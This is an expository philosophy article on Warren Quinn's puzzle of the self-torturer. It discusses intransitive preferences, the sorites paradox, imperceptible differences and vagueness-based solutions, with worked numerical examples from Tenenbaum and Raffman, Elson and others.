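# The Self-Torturer and Other Cases Where Reasonable Steps Lead to a Bad End

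## What is the puzzle of the self-torturer?

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a thought experiment about rational choice over time, which the American philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990. A person can raise an electric current through his own body by one tiny notch a week, and he receives a large sum of money for each notch. He cannot feel the difference any single notch makes, so each one seems well worth taking for the money. But if he takes them all, he ends up in agony and would give back all the money to be rid of it.

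The case illustrates a general problem in the study of dynamic choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly although each choice seems perfectly suited to them. Much ordinary temptation follows this pattern, but usually because of an identifiable failure along the way. For example, the person misjudged the future, or her preferences shifted as the treat came within reach. Quinn's agent, however, knows what is coming, and his preferences never change. The problem can also involve many agents. The British philosopher Derek Parfit had already imagined a thousand "harmless torturers", who each add an unnoticeable amount to other people's pain.

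### Quinn's case

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a medical device that applies current to the body in increments too small for the patient to feel. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000. The self-torturer agrees to carry a portable version, which starts at 0. At the beginning of each week, he may try out and compare any settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting, and each advance earns him $10,000. Outside these trials, he may never turn the dial back.

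Adjacent settings, such as 300 and 301, feel the same to him. He therefore seems to have what the 1994 reprint of *The puzzle of the self-torturer* calls "a clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial every week. But settings far enough apart do feel different, and the high ones are terrible. Reaching the top setting would take 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, and earn him $10 million. Once there, he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

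White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, thinks a thousand increments that nobody can feel can add up to a great deal of pain, and points out that the device causes constant pain for the rest of the man's life. If the man has many years left, the pain need not be especially intense at any given moment to ruin them.

The puzzle's odd terms rule out easy answers. Because of the weekly trial, the self-torturer cannot claim that he didn't know what the higher settings were like. Because the dial only goes up, he cannot climb to 1000, take the money and turn the device off. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* collects two further stipulations from Quinn's text. The first is that the man has all the willpower he needs to stop at a reasonable point. The second is that rationality here is purely instrumental, meaning that it consists in serving the preferences he actually has,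 so telling him that he ought to care less about money does not solve the puzzle.

Quinn thought that most people are in this position in one way or another. His examples, reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), include one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette and one more pleasant moment of idleness. White's example is a doughnut shop on his way to the train. One doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, his health or his bank account, however many he has already eaten or will go on to eat. The same is true of one more page of a novel at bedtime, since another thirty seconds will not ruin anybody's sleep. The philosopher Luke Elson, in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), extends the comparison to flights and other sources of greenhouse gases, each negligible in isolation. Real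 examples are complicated because people are often unsure what a cigarette does to them and tend to favour the present. Quinn's device removes both complications, and the difficulty remains.

### How ordinary wishes run in a circle

A person prefers A to B when she judges A more worth choosing than B. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. They are cyclic if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

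Cyclic preferences are easier to form than one might expect. The encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice gives the example of Jay, who can have a very stimulating job on low pay, a somewhat stimulating job on decent pay, or a dull job on very good pay. He prefers the first to the second, and the second to the third, because the extra pay in each comparison is too small to make him give up the more stimulating work. But he prefers the third to the first because the difference in pay is so large.

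Decision theorists care about transitivity because without it they cannot represent preferences with a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers where the person is indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.

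Choices under uncertainty require numbers that also measure how much better one outcome is than another. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose that a holiday in Amsterdam has utility 0 and one in Cardiff has utility 1. A lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. Someone indifferent between that lottery and a holiday in Bangkok also gives Bangkok a utility of ¾. Orthodox decision theory is the view that a rational agent has transitive preferences and maximises expected utility at each choice.

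The agent in Quinn's case knows what each setting brings, so we can set probabilities aside for now. No set of utilities fits his preferences among the 1,001 settings. Like nearly everyone, he wants more money and less pain. As far as he can tell, stopping for good at 1 is no more painful than stopping for good at 0, and it comes with $10,000, so he prefers 1. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 over 999.

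Now suppose that his preferences were transitive. Since he prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, he would prefer 2 to 0. Since he prefers 3 to 2, he would prefer 3 to 0. After 999 inferences of this kind he would prefer 1000 to 0. In fact he prefers 0 to 1000, because no fortune would make up for a life in that much pain. Writing u(n) for the utility of stopping at setting n, his preferences would require

u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(1000) < u(0),

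and then u(0) would have to be smaller than itself.

This derivation needs only a few assumptions, and none seems peculiar. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), use a payment of $100,000 a step rather than Quinn's $10,000, and assume three things about the agent: he prefers more money to less and less pain to more; from some setting onwards, no sum of money would make a long stay there preferable to setting 0; and nothing else he wants bears on the choice.

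The puzzle resembles a much older one, the sorites paradox or paradox of the heap, which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain cannot make the difference, so two grains do not make a heap either. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists what such an argument needs: an ordered series, neighbours in it that differ slightly or not noticeably, and a description that is true of the first member and false of the last. The word "bearable", applied along Quinn's dial, seems to meet all of these conditions. But unlike someone who only has to say what counts as a heap, the self-torturer has to act every week and live with the result.

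### Why calling him irrational does not settle the matter

According to orthodox decision theory, the self-torturer is irrational because his preferences are not transitive and no utility function fits them. This verdict is hard to believe, but the case exposes no contradiction in the theory, so Tenenbaum and Raffman are careful not to call it a refutation.

They set out the conflict as three claims. First, given a choice between any two adjacent settings, the man would take the higher one and the money. Second, at some setting he would pay to return to 0. Third, neither disposition is irrational, and neither is having both. We can stipulate the first two claims, since they only describe how he would behave, so a defender of the orthodox view must deny the third. But most people would refuse to live under torture for any sum, and most would accept a large sum for a change they could not feel,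 and it is hard to see what is irrational about holding both attitudes.

One response to the puzzle says only that intransitive preferences are irrational and that the self-torturer must replace his. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this the "obstinate" solution and find it plainly unsatisfactory. They seem right, because it doesn't explain what is wrong with the way he evaluates the settings. If his preferences are irrational, a good account should at least explain why they look so reasonable.

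Orthodox theorists have a better reply. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, argues on their behalf that one of the step-by-step preferences must be a mistake. As the money piles up, each further $10,000 is worth less to the man, until at some setting it is no longer worth the added pain. This explains why the preference is mistaken, but it also commits orthodox theorists to saying that at some setting he should turn down $10,000 to avoid a change he cannot detect.

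The puzzle also remains if we give up orthodoxy and accept that cyclic preferences can be perfectly rational. The man still has to decide each week whether to turn up the dial. He could follow his preferences up to 1000, pay back all the money to return to 0 if somebody offered him the chance, and then be ready to start again. Few people would call that rational, whatever they think about transitivity in general.

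Wherever the self-torturer stops, he would prefer some other setting: at 0 he would rather be at 1, at 300 he would rather be at 301, and at 1000 he would rather be at 0. So what is bad about ending at 1000 cannot be merely that he prefers another setting. Andreou's *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015) calls it very misleading to describe the puzzle as one in which he reaches an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. Tenenbaum and Raffman point instead to his attitude to the range as a whole. He regards some outcomes as clearly unacceptable, and he would never pick 1000 in a single choice from all 1,001 settings, yet his preferences between neighbouring settings lead him there.

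### What a solution has to explain

Everyone knows roughly what the self-torturer should do. He should turn the dial at least a few times, make a good deal of money, and stop before the pain gets too bad. White distinguishes a practical question about this advice from two theoretical ones.

To make the advice more specific, we need a rule or strategy by which the man can choose a stopping point, or at least keep out of the range where he would be desperate to undo what he has done. Quinn granted that nothing on the dial marks the place. In the passages that Portmore quotes, he says that there is no discoverable first setting that the man likes less than 0, and none at which his preferences become indeterminate. Elson writes that he himself would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, which on his version of the terms means five turns of the dial, and that £40,000 or £60,000 would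 be reasonable too. Budolfson is more pessimistic about choosing in advance. A trial of each setting shows how it feels for a short while, but not what years of unfamiliar pain would be like or how they would weigh against an unfamiliar amount of wealth, so at the outset the man may not know even roughly where his best settings lie.

A workable strategy would not solve the philosophical puzzle. The self-torturer might draw the number 40 from a hat, stop at that setting and live happily, but we would still need to explain why it was rational to stop.

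White therefore asks what makes it irrational to go all the way to 1000, when each week the man had what looked like a good reason to turn the dial. White also asks how it can be rational to stop anywhere earlier. A man who stops at 300 refuses $10,000 and gets nothing he can feel in exchange, so why is the case for moving to 301 not decisive? It is hard to answer both questions at once. Defending each step makes it look foolish to stop, but anyone who criticises going on seems bound to find fault with some particular step, and no step looks worse than its neighbours.

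White then sets two constraints on an adequate solution. One comes from Tenenbaum and Raffman, who call it Non-Segmentation. Under this constraint, the rational self-torturer must stop before the last setting when he faces the whole series, but he must, or at least may, turn the dial when he faces any one of the choices in isolation.

They support it with the example of Barry, whose preferences would require him to stop no later than a certain setting if he were ever attached to the device. He never is, but he develops chronic back pain as bad as the pain at one of the settings where a self-torturer might stop. Researchers then offer him $100,000 to take part in an experiment on vitamin A absorption. He would receive a single injection of a drug called VitA, which would make his back condition very slightly worse, though he could not notice the difference. Barry knows that many doses would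 eventually leave him in so much pain that he would return any payment to undo them, but the researchers are trustworthy and want to inject him only once. Surely Barry may take the money. Yet his pain and preferences are the same as if he had reached that level of pain by turning a dial. If it is right to stop in that situation and to accept the injection in this one, then the reason for stopping cannot lie in the pain and money at the next setting alone, and must have something to do with the series.

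Tenenbaum and Raffman make a similar point with an amnesiac who gets the same offers as the self-torturer. Each time, he has forgotten the earlier offers, reasonably believes that his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He too ends up in unbearable pain, but it would be harsh to call him irrational, since each choice was sensible given what he knew. The ordinary self-torturer makes the same choices for the same rewards, yet he does seem irrational. The two men differ only in what they know about the series of offers, so a solution has to explain why that knowledge should matter.

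The intuition behind Non-Segmentation is hard to give up. Budolfson describes a variant in which one setting is best, the man is already on it and knows that it is best, and a technician allows him exactly one further step. Taking the step may still seem permissible, because the next setting is worse for him only in ways that look insignificant, while the extra $10,000 looks significant.

However, anyone who defends orthodox decision theory must reject Non-Segmentation, because the theory draws no distinction between a choice inside the series and the same choice on its own. White says that rejecting the principle in effect denies that there is a puzzle to solve. That is too quick if it means dismissing a solution that rejects the principle before hearing the argument for it. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the milder and fairer demand that a solution either comply with the principle or explain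 why it seems so plausible.

White's other constraint is generality. An account must explain why it is irrational to go all the way to 1000 in every case where the agent has these preferences and knows the relevant facts. A self-torturer might form no intention about where to stop. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week, and ends up at 1000. He has broken no resolution, because he never made one, but he has still gone wrong. White thinks this case is a serious problem for the most popular kind of solution, including Quinn's own, in which the agent chooses a stopping point at the start and keeps to it.

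## Can every single step really make no difference?

The self-torturer turns the dial each week because the next setting feels no worse than the present one. If this means that neighbouring settings feel exactly the same, it cannot be true of every step. He feels no pain at 0. If 1 feels exactly the same as 0, he feels no pain at 1. If 2 feels exactly the same as 1, he feels none at 2, and after a thousand such steps he feels none at 1000, yet at 1000 he is in agony. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, raise this objection against Quinn and point out that it holds however small the increments of current are.

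This contradiction concerns only what the settings feel like, not money or preferences, so it would arise even if nobody paid the man. Quinn therefore has to describe the steps in some other way.

### Feeling the same and being impossible to tell apart

Quinn needs to describe the man as unable to tell neighbouring settings apart. Being exactly alike is transitive, so if A is exactly like B and B is exactly like C, then A is exactly like C. Being impossible to tell apart does not seem to be transitive. Morrison (2015), in *Triangulating How Things Look*, imagines Eve, whose eyesight is so poor that she cannot distinguish two points less than a millimetre apart. She cannot tell a point from a second one 0.6 millimetres to its right, or the second from a third 0.6 millimetres further on, but she can tell the first from the third, because they are 1.2 millimetres apart.

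The same thing happens with colours. Morrison's Jonah compares three red paint chips, two at a time. He cannot tell the first from the second or the second from the third, so he concludes that all three have the same paint on them. Then he puts the first beside the third and sees a difference.

A row of settings could run from comfort to agony in this way even if the man could not tell any two neighbours apart. But Quinn claims more than this. In the passages that Voorhoeve and Binmore quote, he writes that the self-torturer "cannot feel any difference in comfort between adjacent settings", and explains that the increments are "too small to make any difference in comfort". The first claim is compatible with agony at 1000. The second makes the money seem to come with no loss of comfort, but it cannot hold at every step if the man is in agony by 1000.

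The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in a 2011 post on his blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, traces the problem to an ambiguity in "feels the same". The phrase can mean that the man detects no difference or that there is none. If he merely detects none, setting 1 may hurt slightly more than setting 0. One reader asked what a difference in feeling could be if the person feeling it cannot detect it. Chappell answered that people can be wrong about their own experiences. He liked another reader's less mysterious suggestion that two pains may feel alike when the man compares them with each other, yet differ in how they compare with a third pain, which is also a difference in how they feel.

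Some philosophers would not grant Quinn even the weaker description. Delia Graff (2001), in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, argues that indiscriminability is transitive, at least for how things look. Otherwise, she says, we would have to give up two truisms: that if two things look the same, the way they look is the same, and that if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other. Her opponents think experience plainly refutes her, because a spectrum can look as if it changes smoothly from red to orange, and surely a thin enough slice of it looks uniform.

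Graff denies that smooth change requires slices that look uniform. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Tolerance and Continuity* (2009), she proposes a definition like the one mathematicians use for continuous functions. A change in colour looks continuous if, for any amount of change, however small, there is some width such that the colour looks to change by less than that amount within any narrower region. A region can meet this condition without looking uniform. Pain could rise smoothly along Quinn's dial in the same way, with no two settings feeling identical.

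*Perceptual indiscriminability*, a reply to Graff, defends Crispin Wright's proof that indiscriminability is not transitive. Wright starts from the fact that a series of unnoticeably small changes can add up to a noticeable one. According to the reply, Graff misunderstood Wright's assumption that such smooth spectra are possible, and their possibility follows from the limits of our powers of discrimination and a plausible assumption about physics.

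Quinn's argument has a problem whether Graff or Wright is right. If Graff's view holds for pain as well as colour, a self-torturer who can tell setting 0 from setting 1000 can also tell some neighbouring settings apart. If Wright is right, the self-torturer may be unable to tell any neighbouring settings apart, but then his failure to notice a difference does not show that two settings are equally painful.

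### Counting the labels

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, offer a way to detect the hidden differences. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's slightly simplified version, the self-torturer spends a trial period experiencing the settings many times, in different orders. Each time, he describes what he feels as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, without having to compare one setting with another. At the end he receives a report of how often he used each description at each setting.

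Suppose that he always calls setting 0 "not painful" and never calls setting 1000 that. Write f(n) for the share of occasions on which he applies this label to setting n. The drops in f from each setting to the next must add up to the whole drop:

[f(0) − f(1)] + [f(1) − f(2)] + … + [f(999) − f(1000)] = f(0) − f(1000) = 1.

If neighbouring settings never differed, every bracket would be zero and so would the sum. At least one of the thousand drops must therefore be a tenth of a percentage point or more. Tenenbaum and Raffman give an example of the kind of gap the self-torturer might find. At one setting he answers "moderately painful" on 3.7% of occasions and "slightly painful" on the rest, and at the next setting he answers "moderately painful" on 4%.

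Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that it would be unreasonable for the man to ignore such a gap, because it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Since he cares about pain, he should count the higher setting as worse in that respect, even though he cannot feel the difference when he moves between the two. He can then weigh the extra pain he should expect against each payment, and at some setting the payment will no longer outweigh it. Arntzenius and McCarthy apply the same reasoning to harms that many people cause together. Shelly Kagan has also argued that some step must matter in those cases.

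Nobody could find a gap of this size by casual testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.7% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level, the man would need about 64,000 labels for each setting. But he can work out the average harm of a single step without knowing which steps hurt, by comparing settings a hundred apart, where the labels differ a great deal.

Voorhoeve and Binmore describe each setting by the probability of each level of discomfort, because random processes in the nervous system may make the same setting feel different at different moments. They count two settings as feeling the same only if these probabilities are identical. In their made-up example, the man has $100,000 at setting 10, and at any given time he has a 0.82 chance of feeling no discomfort and a 0.18 chance of feeling slight discomfort. At setting 11 he has $110,000, and the chances are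 0.81 and 0.19.

He now faces an ordinary trade-off between money and discomfort. One extra percentage point means about ten more minutes of slight discomfort in each sixteen-hour day, or about 2,300 hours over forty years. The $10,000 works out to a little over $4 an hour, which some people would accept and others would not. Chappell likewise remarks that an increase too small to detect may still be large given how long it lasts.

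Even if human senses are coarse, it does not follow that some changes in current are too small ever to register. Voorhoeve and Binmore illustrate this with a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. If somebody keeps raising the voltage from zero by tiny increments, one of those increments must eventually change the display from 0 to 1.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that it seems natural to say neighbouring settings feel the same because people imagine comparing two settings in isolation, when what the man feels at a setting may depend on where he has just been. Suppose that when he comes straight from 0, he reports "great pain" 51% of the time at setting 750 and "very great pain" 49% of the time, while at 751 the percentages are reversed. But when he goes back and forth between 750 and 751, he gives each report exactly half the time at both. He will then find no difference as long as he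 compares only these two settings. His memory might also mislead him, if he always remembers the first of two similar pains as having been just like the second.

Neither effect keeps the pain constant over the whole climb. On the way up he experiences 750 after 749 and 751 after 750, and somewhere along the way the probabilities have to change. So two settings that can't be told apart when compared only with each other can still be told apart by comparing each with other settings in the series. Quinn's weekly trial lets the man discover this, since he can return to 0 before trying each setting.

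### Comparing neighbours with a third setting

He could also tell neighbouring settings apart by triangulation, which means comparing each with a third. In Chappell's example, the man cannot distinguish 1 from 2 or 2 from 3, but he notices that 3 is more painful than 1. Since 3 is noticeably worse than 1 but not than 2, he can infer that 2 is worse than 1.

Quinn anticipated this argument and tried to rule it out. In a passage that Tenenbaum and Raffman quote, he wrote that whether triangulation is possible is an open empirical question. If some increments are too small to detect directly, there might be even smaller ones that triangulation cannot detect either, and he wanted his case to involve increments that small. Joe Rachiele, commenting on Chappell's post, took this condition to be essential to the puzzle. On his reading, Quinn's man is indifferent between two pains only if he could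 never tell them apart by any means, so telling him about differences he could detect indirectly is beside the point.

Tenenbaum and Raffman prove that no such series is possible. Suppose that the man cannot tell any setting from the next, and that triangulation never works, so if he cannot tell a setting from n, he cannot tell it from n + 1 either. He cannot tell 0 from 1, so he cannot tell 0 from 2. It follows that he cannot tell 0 from 3, and so on up to 1000, which is absurd.

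Triangulation must succeed for at least one pair of adjacent settings. As the man compares higher and higher settings with 0, there must be a first one that he can tell from it. If that is 41, he can tell 40 from 41 because 41 feels different from 0 and 40 does not. Smaller increments would only change where this happens. Other reference points may separate other pairs, but nothing guarantees that every pair can be separated.

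Finding such a pair in practice is harder. The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that triangulation would let people make implausibly fine distinctions. Two points might be a nanometre apart, with a third just over a millimetre from one and just under a millimetre from the other. Eve could tell the first two apart by comparing each with the third, although she cannot directly see differences almost a million times larger.

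Morrison agrees that this is incredible. He explains that our senses are noisy, so one comparison does not settle whether a person can tell two things apart. He compares the task to sorting coins by whether they are biased towards tails. A few flips are enough to identify a heavily biased coin, but the closer a coin is to fair, the more flips it takes. If the number of flips is limited, the sorter will not be able to classify some coins. In the same way, Jonah cannot reliably sort colours that lie close to the boundary between those he can and cannot tell from a given chip. When two chips are very similar, triangulating between them would usually take extraordinarily long.

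If pain is as noisy as vision, the self-torturer may never learn whether 40 or 41 is the first setting he can tell from 0. Morrison cautions that his objection might not extend to the felt qualities of experience, as opposed to the colours of objects, and pain seems closer to a felt quality. Either way, noise limits only what the man can find out. For the proof to work, there must be a boundary between the settings he can tell from 0 and those he cannot, but he doesn't need to know where it is.

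### When each step hurts a little

So the self-torturer can no longer say that none of the steps he takes for $10,000 makes his pain worse, only that each makes it at most slightly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that some neighbouring settings must be distinguishable by triangulation, but they think the puzzle remains because each step still makes so little difference.

They first question whether the frequencies of labels measure anything the man cares about. At each stage he might care only about how he feels right now, and he may feel no difference between two settings now even if he would describe them differently on other occasions. This reply seems weak when the choice binds him for life. He will spend a great many moments at the higher setting, and he can use the frequencies to estimate how many of them he will call moderately painful.

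Their next reply does not depend on imperceptible differences. Suppose that each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation, and that every cigarette gives the same pleasure. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, somebody who smoked twenty a day for 27 years would have about an 86% chance of at least one such mutation. Many people would accept the risk of a single cigarette but refuse the accumulated risk. But the smoker faces the same trade-off every time, so no cigarette is a worse choice than the one before. Unless she is exactly indifferent, orthodox decision theory allows her only to smoke every time or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits for her health seems perfectly rational.

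They also point out that Quinn's puzzle does not require settings that the man cannot tell apart. Suppose that every step hurts slightly but noticeably more than the one before. Taking the money for any single step while refusing the whole series still seems just as reasonable. Voorhoeve and Binmore also take this version seriously, although they trace its appeal to a habit of ignoring small differences when another difference is large.

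Arntzenius and McCarthy, like Budolfson after them, expect money to lose value for the man as he gets richer, until he refuses a payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he might first reach a setting from which he would give back all the money to return to 0. Whether he does depends on how quickly the slight pains build up and how quickly money loses its value for him. Larger payments at the higher settings could greatly slow that loss of value.

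Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply will not persuade an orthodox theorist. If a utility function u fits the man's preferences, then u(k) − u(0) is the sum of his gains and losses at each step from 0 to k. If he would rather be at 0 than at k, that sum is negative, so at least one step must have been a loss, however large the payments were. Their reply works only if his attitudes to the settings do not fit on a single scale, because he would accept each slight increase in pain for money but would not accept the total for any amount. Measuring his pain more precisely would not settle the matter, since the two sides could agree on exactly how much every step hurts and still disagree about whether he may rationally have those attitudes.

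## Is it the paradox of the heap in another form?

The self-torturer's reasoning looks a lot like the paradox of the heap, and most philosophers think the heap argument contains a mistake. If he makes the same mistake, then at least one of his weekly trades is bad, however good it looks, and his case gives us no reason to abandon orthodox decision theory. Elson (2016) defends this diagnosis in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*.

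### Why some grain must matter

The heap argument depends on a tolerance principle, a claim that one small step can never change whether a description applies. For heaps, the principle is that if n grains make a heap, then n − 1 grains make one too. This sounds right for any number we try, but if we start with a large heap and apply the principle enough times, we have to conclude that even five grains make a heap.

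Most theories of vagueness therefore reject tolerance principles. They fall into two broad groups, with different explanations of why it is so hard to say where such a principle fails.

According to epistemic theories, there is a sharp line between heaps and other piles, but we cannot know where it is. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that the line depends on how speakers use the word "heap", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. We cannot find the line by looking either. If 60 grains are the fewest that make a heap, someone who looks at 60 grains and calls them a heap is right only by luck, since 59 grains would have looked the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even defenders of this theory find it intuitively implausible.

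On the other family of views, it is indeterminate where the line falls. On these views no investigation could find the smallest heap because, as Williams (2014) puts it in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, sometimes "the facts run out". The best-known version, supervaluationism, considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. Suppose we could reasonably draw the line for "heap" anywhere from 50 to 70 grains. Then 100 grains are a heap wherever we draw it, 10 grains are not, and for 60 grains the matter is indeterminate. Wherever we draw the line, some grain makes the difference, so it is true that some grain does. But it is a different grain each time, so it is not true of any particular grain that it makes the difference. Critics find it strange that "some grain makes the difference" could be true when no one could say which grain, even in principle.

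Despite this disagreement, both families deny that every step in such a series is harmless. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, points out that this denial does not fully solve the paradox, because we also need to know why the tolerance principle seemed true. In later work she suggests an explanation. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard gains little by distinguishing between two trees of almost the same height, so when he compares them he treats them as the same for his purposes. What counts as "tall" depends on those purposes, so the line between tall and not tall never falls between the two trees he is looking at, although it must fall somewhere in the row.

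### The shepherd who never starts

In 1979 the historian of political thought Richard Tuck turned the heap into a practical problem. In the passage that Elson quotes, a shepherd sets out in the morning to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills. He has all day, which is more than enough time. But finding a stone takes effort, and one stone never makes the difference between having a cairn and not having one. So he sees no reason to pick up a stone now, and a few minutes later he still sees none. Eventually it is too late to build a cairn, and there is no point in collecting stones.

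The shepherd seems to do what is best at every moment and still ends up without the cairn he wanted. Elson thinks the shepherd failed to do what was best at one of those moments, and shows why with a version of the case in which everything is precise.

In this version, a shepherd called John wants a cairn by nightfall, which is ten hours away. Having one is worth 200 units of utility to him. A cairn takes 15 stones. Each stone takes 30 minutes to move, and he loses 4 units of utility each time because he misses an episode of his favourite television show. Once he starts, he cannot stop until nightfall, and a partial cairn is worth nothing.

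| John starts after | Stones moved | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 20 | 200 − 80 = 120 |
| 2 hours | 16 | 200 − 64 = 136 |
| 2.5 hours | 15 | 200 − 60 = 140 |
| 3 hours | 14 | 0 − 56 = −56 |
| 5 hours | 10 | 0 − 40 = −40 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

John should watch television for two and a half hours and then build. Each half-hour of waiting gains him 4 units, except the sixth, which loses him 196. Orthodox decision theory is right at every stage. It implies that he should wait five times and then start, and that if he has foolishly waited a sixth time, he should not build at all.

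Tuck's shepherd has the same problem without an exact number of stones to aim for. He relies on the tolerance principle that if n stones form a cairn, so do n − 1. This is plainly true of large piles and trivially true of very small ones, which were not cairns to begin with. It fails somewhere in between, though exactly where is unknowable or indeterminate. Since he would rather build a cairn with fewer stones, the principle also seems to show that 19 stones are better than 20, 18 better than 19, and so on down to 5 better than 6. If each of these claims were true, 5 stones would be better than 20, which is absurd because 5 stones are not a cairn.

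So the shepherd does not always do better by waiting, and orthodox theory never required him to wait all day. Elson calls the shepherd's predicament a practical sorites. A philosopher who isn't sure whether twelve stones make a cairn can call the case borderline without deciding either way, but the shepherd has to start work or keep waiting.

Chappell doubts that anybody has a problem of quite this kind. In the blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), he argues that the shepherd has no reason to care whether his stones count as a "cairn". The shepherd wants a pile that will guide him, and a given pile will either be big enough for him to notice or not. If Chappell is right, the shepherd faces ordinary uncertainty about how many stones he needs. In John's units, another stone is worth moving whenever it has more than a 2% chance of making the pile big enough to notice, since 4 is 2%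 of 200. This also explains why he should start in time, without any theory of vagueness.

### Is this pain worth this payment?

Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the comparison with the heap in a footnote. The comparison treats the self-torturer as moving from clearly bearable pains to clearly unbearable ones and trying to find where the bearable ones end. They reply that at each step he must also decide whether the extra pain is worth the payment, given how much pain he is already in, and they think this decision is the source of the puzzle.

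Elson has two answers. First, Tenenbaum and Raffman want to show that orthodox theory fails for vague projects in general, so they cannot rely on a special feature of the self-torturer. Many of their other examples, such as writing a book, have no such feature and look just like the shepherd's case.

Elson's other answer concerns the self-torturer himself. A sensible self-torturer isn't looking for the last bearable pain, since he ought to stop long before it. But "worth the money" is also vague. It clearly applies to the first few turns of the dial and clearly doesn't apply to turns near the end, yet neighbouring turns hardly differ. The comparison between pain and money therefore forms its own sorites series.

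### A best setting that nobody can find

Elson again begins with a precise version. Each payment is worth 5 units to the man, so the money he has at setting n is worth 5n. The cost of the pain is about 1.333 to the power of n, so it grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The net value of stopping at n is

u(n) = 5n − 1.333ⁿ.

| Setting | Money | Pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
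| 9 | 45 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 75 | 74.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 80 | 99.4 | −19.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 313.8 | −213.8 |

(At setting 0 the formula charges one unit for pain that the man doesn't feel. Removing that unit everywhere would change none of the comparisons.)

The tenth and eleventh turns each add 5 units of money, but the tenth adds about 4.4 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.9. A man who maximises utility at each choice therefore turns the dial ten times and stops. If he goes on, his net gain shrinks until almost nothing is left at 15, and at 16 he would give back all the money to return to 0.

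Elson chose these curves for convenience. He assumes only that the man cares about nothing but money and pain, that the first turns are worth taking, and that some later settings are worse than setting 0. At least one of the curves must bend, because if every turn brought the same benefit and the same harm, either all would be worth taking or none would. In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), Chappell adds that if a hundred equal increases in pain outweigh a hundred equal payments, but the first few trades are worth making, then the hundredth is not.

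Elson then makes the best setting vague by assuming, plausibly, that nobody has perfectly definite and knowable preferences between pain and money. Suppose the man's attitudes settle only that each payment is worth between 4 and 6 units. The formula makes the best setting 9 if a payment is worth 4, 10 if it is worth 5, and 11 if it is worth 6. On any of these values, the first nine turns are worth taking and the twelfth and all later ones are not, while the tenth and eleventh are borderline. The man should stop somewhere in this borderline range, and Elson thinks he may simply pick a setting within it.

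The tolerance principle in this case is that if setting k does not maximise utility, neither does setting k + 1. In the precise model, the principle fails exactly once, at k = 9. In the vague version it still fails, but the point where it fails is unknowable or indeterminate. Elson takes the principle to be equivalent to the claim that the man always does best by turning the dial. That claim is then false too, and the supposed conflict with orthodox theory disappears.

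An anonymous reviewer objected that this principle is much less compelling than the one about heaps. Elson replies that everybody already finds it compelling that each further turn is worth taking, or Quinn's case would not have troubled anyone. He explains this by comparing borderline ranges. The range for "cairn" may be only about five stones wide, which is enough to produce a paradox. The range on a dial with a thousand settings could be much wider, and it seems incredible that the balance tips at any particular setting in it.

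The model assumes that a single scale measures both the man's pain and his money, which Tenenbaum and Raffman deny, so it cannot prove that his attitudes fit an orthodox utility function. But it answers the point in their footnote, because it shows how someone who weighs pain against money at every step could still be in a sorites series.

### After he has gone too far

The shepherd and the self-torturer differ in what they should do once they have made their mistake. After three hours, it is too late for John to build a cairn, and he should go on watching television, because every further half-hour takes him from −56 back towards 0. The self-torturer at 16 has also missed his best stopping point, but telling him that he may as well carry on would be terrible advice.

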